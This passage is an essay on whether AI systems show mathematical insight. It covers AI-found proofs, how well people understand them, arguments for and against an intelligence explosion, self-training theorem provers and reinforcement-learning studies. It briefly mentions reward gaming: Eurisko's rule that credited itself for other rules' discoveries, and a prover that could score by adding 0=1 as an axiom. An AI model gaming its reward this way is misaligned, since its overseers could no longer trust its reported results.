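Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that the quasi-Riemann proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with" and that people may have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. Most people would count foresight as insight, but perhaps not mental capacity, and we can't tell from the finished proof which of them the machine supplied.

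#### Fruitful questions

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that in some cases algorithms were already formulating a conjecture, proving it and verifying the proof with minimal human intervention. But picking conjectures that matter is harder than stating them. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, all of them dead ends. People had posed all the famous problems that AI systems solved in 2026, so those successes don't show whether AI can pick conjectures that matter.

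#### New concepts

In March, Tao said that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because proving it would need new concepts. According to Understanding AI, he was fairly sure that a proof would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Claude's lengthening chain of theta lifts may turn out to be the sort of thing he had in mind. But on a first reading, the proof seemed to Tao to use the full power of the modern Langlands programme, a web of conjectures and theorems that links number theory to other parts of mathematics. The mathematician Filippo Nuccio said it seemed to contain practically all the number theory of the last 50 years. If they are right, most of the concepts in the proof came from people.

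It can also take a long time to find out whether a new idea is useful. In *Terence Tao*, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the solar system at first made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's. Other mathematicians would have to use the chain of theta lifts on their own problems before anyone could call it an important concept.

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a cleaner experiment, which he calls the AlphaZero Test and which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes. It concerns a conjecture that Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916. Multiply out this infinite product:

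$$q(1-q)^{24}(1-q^2)^{24}(1-q^3)^{24}\cdots = q - 24q^2 + 252q^3 - 1472q^4 + \cdots$$

The coefficient of $q^n$ is called τ(n). Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, the size of τ(p) is at most $2p^{11/2}$. For p = 2, the size is 24 and the limit is about 90.5. Pierre Deligne completed a proof in 1974, using a large body of geometry that he and others had developed over the previous decades. In Sarnak's test, a theorem prover would have to decide the conjecture from its elementary statement, with no outside data or theory. To succeed, it would have to reinvent ideas like those in Deligne's proof, which it could not have read about, or find a proof that doesn't need them.

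#### Explanation

The best controlled evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never posted online. For its second batch, expert referees graded solutions by four AI systems for correctness and exposition. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, meaning its solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

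Longer AI proofs have been much harder to read. Radziwiłł called OpenAI's quasi-Riemann papers horribly written and said any journal would reject them outright. Youness Lamzouri tried to read Claude's paper on its August result and gave up after two hours, though he later found a more intuitive route to the result. Tao complains that AI systems often dwell on trivialities and rush through or even obscure the most novel steps. Such writing is some evidence against insight, because an author who understood the argument would normally know which steps needed explaining. It could also mean that nobody has trained the systems to write for mathematicians.

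Discussing an AI proof with an AI system may help people understand it better than reading a paper. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales first asks an AI system for the proof's new ideas and overall picture, then tries to fill in the details himself. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes that AI will eventually surpass people at interpreting and explaining proofs, as well as at finding them. He said this before the Riemann proof, which would be a good test of that hope.

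### How far people have explained the AI proofs

Tao divides work on a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, an author explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and it becomes part of the textbooks. AI and Lean mainly speed up the first two, so Tao predicts "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up faster than people can absorb them. He wrote in August that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and one appeared three months later.

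Better writing might not fully solve the problem. Tao thinks an explanation can be too smooth, because human authors leave signs of where they struggled, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. When he was much younger, he struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and learned from the effort how Bourgain thought.

People have made the quickest progress with short results. Tao published a post digesting the Jacobian counterexample on 21 July, the same month Alpöge and Claude found it. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites the post. He used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of the calculations.

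The Riemann proof is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing a guide to it with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Superinteressante reports that the second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages, and that a central step still depends on 13 hypotheses the guide doesn't prove. Olga Holtz's six-page note covers another part of the proof, the fourth-power criterion. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understood the proof. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge has promised to write out the proof properly, and Tao has pointed out that there is at least a human author to consult.

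There are reasons to expect more progress. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks researchers can split a long proof into parts and study them one at a time. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that when an author skips a step with a phrase such as "by standard arguments", readers will be able to ask a language model for a justification that both people and computers can check. Alpöge thinks that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy" and that most of his argument will be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one.

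He may be wrong about that. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by using a computer to check a huge number of cases. Mathematicians have had 50 years to study the proof, and Tao says they still have no conceptually clear one. The theorem may have no short explanation, in which case a more capable mind could consider all the cases at once but would not find a simpler reason behind them.

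## Whether self-improvement yields new mathematical ability in practice

AI systems might produce more capable minds by improving themselves or designing their successors. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected an ultraintelligent machine to design better machines than people can, and those machines to design still better ones. Gödel's theorems don't prevent machines from improving in this way.

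### The argument for an explosion

Chalmers set out Good's reasoning step by step in 2010. Suppose that intelligence can be measured, and that people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than they are:

1. The machine is also at least 10 per cent better than its makers at designing intelligent machines.
2. Its makers could build something 10 per cent above their own level, so the machine can build something at least 10 per cent above its own.
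3. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to every machine after that.
4. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process.

Step 1 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers allows that a disaster or a shortage of resources could interrupt the process. He thinks the most likely reason for it to stop is that people or machines would not want it to continue, but he finds it far from obvious that anything would stop it.

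A separate argument concerns speed. If computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers run on those computers, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point, but Chalmers saw little reason to think that human thought is close to them.

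He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. The table compares two series of gains, measured in percentage points of the starting level:

| Successor | Total gain if every gain is 10 | Total gain if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 20 | 15 |
| 3rd | 30 | 17.5 |
| 10th | 100 | 19.98 |
| 100th | 1,000 | just under 20 |

The first total grows without limit, while the second never passes 20. Both processes improve at every step, so we can't tell from a few early successes which one we are in. The total can also grow without limit even if the gains shrink. If the nth gain is 10/n (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total eventually passes any number, but it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach 100.

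Chalmers restated the argument without relying on a single measure of intelligence. His version needs only some ability, such as programming skill, that increases the power to create systems with more of that ability. An explosion in programming skill would produce great mathematicians only if mathematical ability rose with it. Chalmers expected many abilities to rise together, but called this an open question.

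### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach the human level, but denies that we have good reason to expect explosive growth after that. He thinks that prediction needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

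His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. People find the easy ones first, so even a better researcher has fewer easy ones left to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies spent far more on research as its productivity fell eighteen-fold.

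Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations takes time, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His last objection is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear increases in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. But this objection depends on the scale. Gaining 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that growth can look explosive on one measure of intelligence and ordinary on another.

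Thorstad's criticism of the evidence for proportionality is more convincing. Chalmers pointed out that Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example is also about design ability rather than intelligence, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

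These objections make it hard to be confident that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent than people. They are much weaker as objections to a modest improvement, and Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent "a hop, skip or jump" beyond present knowledge. In mathematics, a modest improvement might be enough to surpass people.

### How a prover learns from its own proofs

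The clearest examples of self-improvement in mathematics are programs that train on their own proofs. A typical one works like this:

1. Start with a neural network that has learned to write Lean proofs, usually by imitating human ones.
2. Give it a large collection of statements without proofs, and have it write many attempts at each.
3. Run Lean on every attempt, and keep the ones it accepts.
4. Train the network on these, so that it becomes more likely to take similar steps in future.
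5. Return to the statements that it failed to prove, add harder ones, and repeat.

A neural prover that uses Lean to check its proofs can test each new version of itself, whereas the Gödel machine had to prove in advance that a change would help. Lean rejects invalid proofs even when the network is badly trained.

Many systems also learn from their failures. Suppose a network makes eight attempts at a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common method compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar{r}$ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

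$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, it scores about 2.65 and each failure scores about −0.38. Training then makes the successful attempt much more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the network learns nothing from the problem. The network therefore needs a steady supply of problems it can solve only some of the time.

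### AlphaProof and other provers

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a network of this kind with a search like AlphaZero's. To get enough problems, the company used a language model to translate about a million from ordinary language into Lean, producing some 80 million formal statements. A mistranslated problem can still be useful practice, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the Lean statement as written. For a very hard problem, it can also generate many variations and train on those first.

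AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. But its proofs were not in its training data, and it gained much of its skill by practising on its own proofs.

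In 2025 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma of Stanford built STP, a system that also makes up its own problems. Its conjecturer writes new statements related to theorems the system has already seen, and its prover tries to prove them. The conjecturer trains on statements the prover can prove only occasionally, so the problems become harder as the prover improves. Dong and Ma reported that STP proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of competition-style problems. The previous best, from a system that practised only on a fixed list of problems, was 13.2 per cent.

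DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also from 2025, uses a large language model to split a theorem into smaller statements, proves these separately and trains on the combined proof. DeepSeek reported that it solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for university students. A few months later, Goedel-Prover-V2 reported solving 86 with a model about a twentieth of the size. That model practised on problems of gradually increasing difficulty and used Lean's error messages to correct its proofs. All these scores are self-reported, although anyone with the proofs can check them in Lean.

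*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) examines how many theorems a conjecturer and prover like STP's could prove. It treats theorems as points in a network, with links between neighbouring ones. If the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially even when the conjecturer moves from theorem to theorem at random. But proving more theorems doesn't necessarily increase ability, since a program could prove 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever without learning anything.

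### New ability or greater reliability

Training on correct answers may make a model more reliable at what it can already do without teaching it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem each time, then

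$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Here is an invented example with two problems, A and B:

| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if you can ask only once, but the original, or base, model is better if you can ask 256 times and recognise a correct answer.

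Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

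With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They also found that the base model could already have produced the trained models' solutions. They concluded that this kind of training cannot take a model beyond what its base model can do, whereas imitating a stronger model can.

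#### Gains that the average conceals

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 often falls, but argue that this doesn't mean the model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem about once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256. The extra training still makes the model concentrate on the solutions it already produces most often, and it can stop finding rare solutions to other problems. On two difficult tests, most of the training raised average pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

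They also followed the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. They could train on these problems because their method penalised every failed attempt instead of comparing it with the group's average.

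The improved method raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on a 2025 American competition. The competition has only 30 problems, so the model solved 19 instead of 16. On the other three tests, the gain was less than half a percentage point. A problem that a model fails to solve in 256 attempts also isn't necessarily beyond it, because a model with a one in a thousand chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 77 per cent of the time.

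Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) reported larger gains in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed, gave it worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, and then trained it on its own attempts. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', while ordinary training lowered it by half a point. A teacher wrote the worked solutions, so this is not pure self-improvement, but it is evidence that a small amount of outside help can produce large gains.

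#### Hard problems and forgetting

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. In one experiment they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some common and others rare, and then rewarded it for correct answers. Extra practice on the rare digits at first widened the range of images it could recognise, but with more practice it began to forget the common digits and the range shrank.

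They found a similar trade-off in language models. Training on hard problems does the most to extend what a model can solve, but long training on them makes it worse at easy ones. The gains are visible in unfamiliar subjects, where the model has little to forget, but the losses can hide them in mathematics, which the base models have already practised a great deal. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly concludes that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

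Other experiments support parts of both positions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes a model's final answers but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares training that only makes a model's likely answers more likely with training that rewards correct answers. The first brought limited gains and could be unstable, while the second could bring much larger ones, so rewarding correct answers does more than reinforce likely ones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that models learn a response more easily if they already produce it sometimes. A sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can still teach them responses they would almost never have produced.

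For long proofs, the distinction between new ability and greater reliability may not matter much. If a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95 per cent per step, it will complete the proof more than a third of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice it can now prove something that it couldn't before.

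The experiments are also a poor guide to the best provers. Most used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and checked only final answers. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a model needs something extra to discover new kinds of solution, such as search, outside tools or a well-chosen sequence of problems. AlphaProof has search and a supply of easier variations. So the evidence supports Yue and colleagues about the simplest kind of training, but it doesn't support the claim that a prover can never go beyond the model it started from.

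### What a checker cannot judge

Lean can check whether a proof of a statement is correct, but not whether the statement was worth proving. A program that writes proofs can therefore be given an exact reward, while one that chooses questions, concepts or axioms needs some other measure of success and may learn to score well on it without producing worthwhile mathematics.

STP's conjecturer learns to produce statements that are hard for the prover but not impossible. This keeps the prover learning, but a statement can be hard just because it is long and messy. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* notes that conjecturers tend to produce artificially complicated theorems that are not fundamental. It proposes rewarding variety, using a measure of how closely related two theorems are. That should stop a conjecturer from repeatedly producing versions of the same problem,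 but varied theorems can still be uninteresting.

Concepts are harder to judge, because a definition's usefulness may become clear only decades later. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM, which started with simple ideas about sets and used hand-written rules of thumb to decide which new concepts were interesting. It rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, then stopped producing worthwhile concepts. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own rules of thumb. One of the rules it created earned a high score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

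George Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write and improve small programs that score how interesting a concept is. With these programs, a system rediscovered more of elementary number theory than with earlier hand-written ones. But mathematicians had already decided that those concepts matter, and nobody has a list of the concepts that will matter in future mathematics.

Rewarding a program for each theorem it proves would be most dangerous if it could also choose its own axioms. It would do best by adding 0 = 1, from which it could prove everything. Penalising contradictions would rule out that axiom, but a subtler contradiction might go unnoticed for centuries.

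### AI systems that do AI research

A prover that trains on its own proofs improves within a design that people chose. Good and Chalmers had in mind machines that also invent better designs. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The figures are self-reported, and the company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

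Thorstad's point about bottlenecks helps explain how the first figure could rise so quickly without the pace doubling. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to eliminate half of the time to double the pace this way. The comparison is rough, because 26 per cent of the work may not take 26 per cent of the time, and AI systems can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

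Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose each improvement makes research 10 per cent faster, but the next one takes 20 per cent more work to find. Each round then takes about 9 per cent longer than the one before, and progress slows down. If the next improvement takes only 5 per cent more work, each round is about 5 per cent shorter. If the first round took a month and these percentages held, any number of rounds would fit into 22 months. A fairly small change in how quickly ideas become harder to find can therefore make the difference between explosive progress and a slowdown. We can't tell which we are in from a rising share of research led by AI.

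Faster AI research would also have to produce better mathematicians, not just cheaper models or better programmers. Researchers could test this by having AI systems design several generations of provers without human help, and giving every generation the same computing power and the same unsolved problems. If each generation solved more problems than the last, and the gains did not shrink, that would be much better evidence for Chalmers's thesis than the example of Turing.
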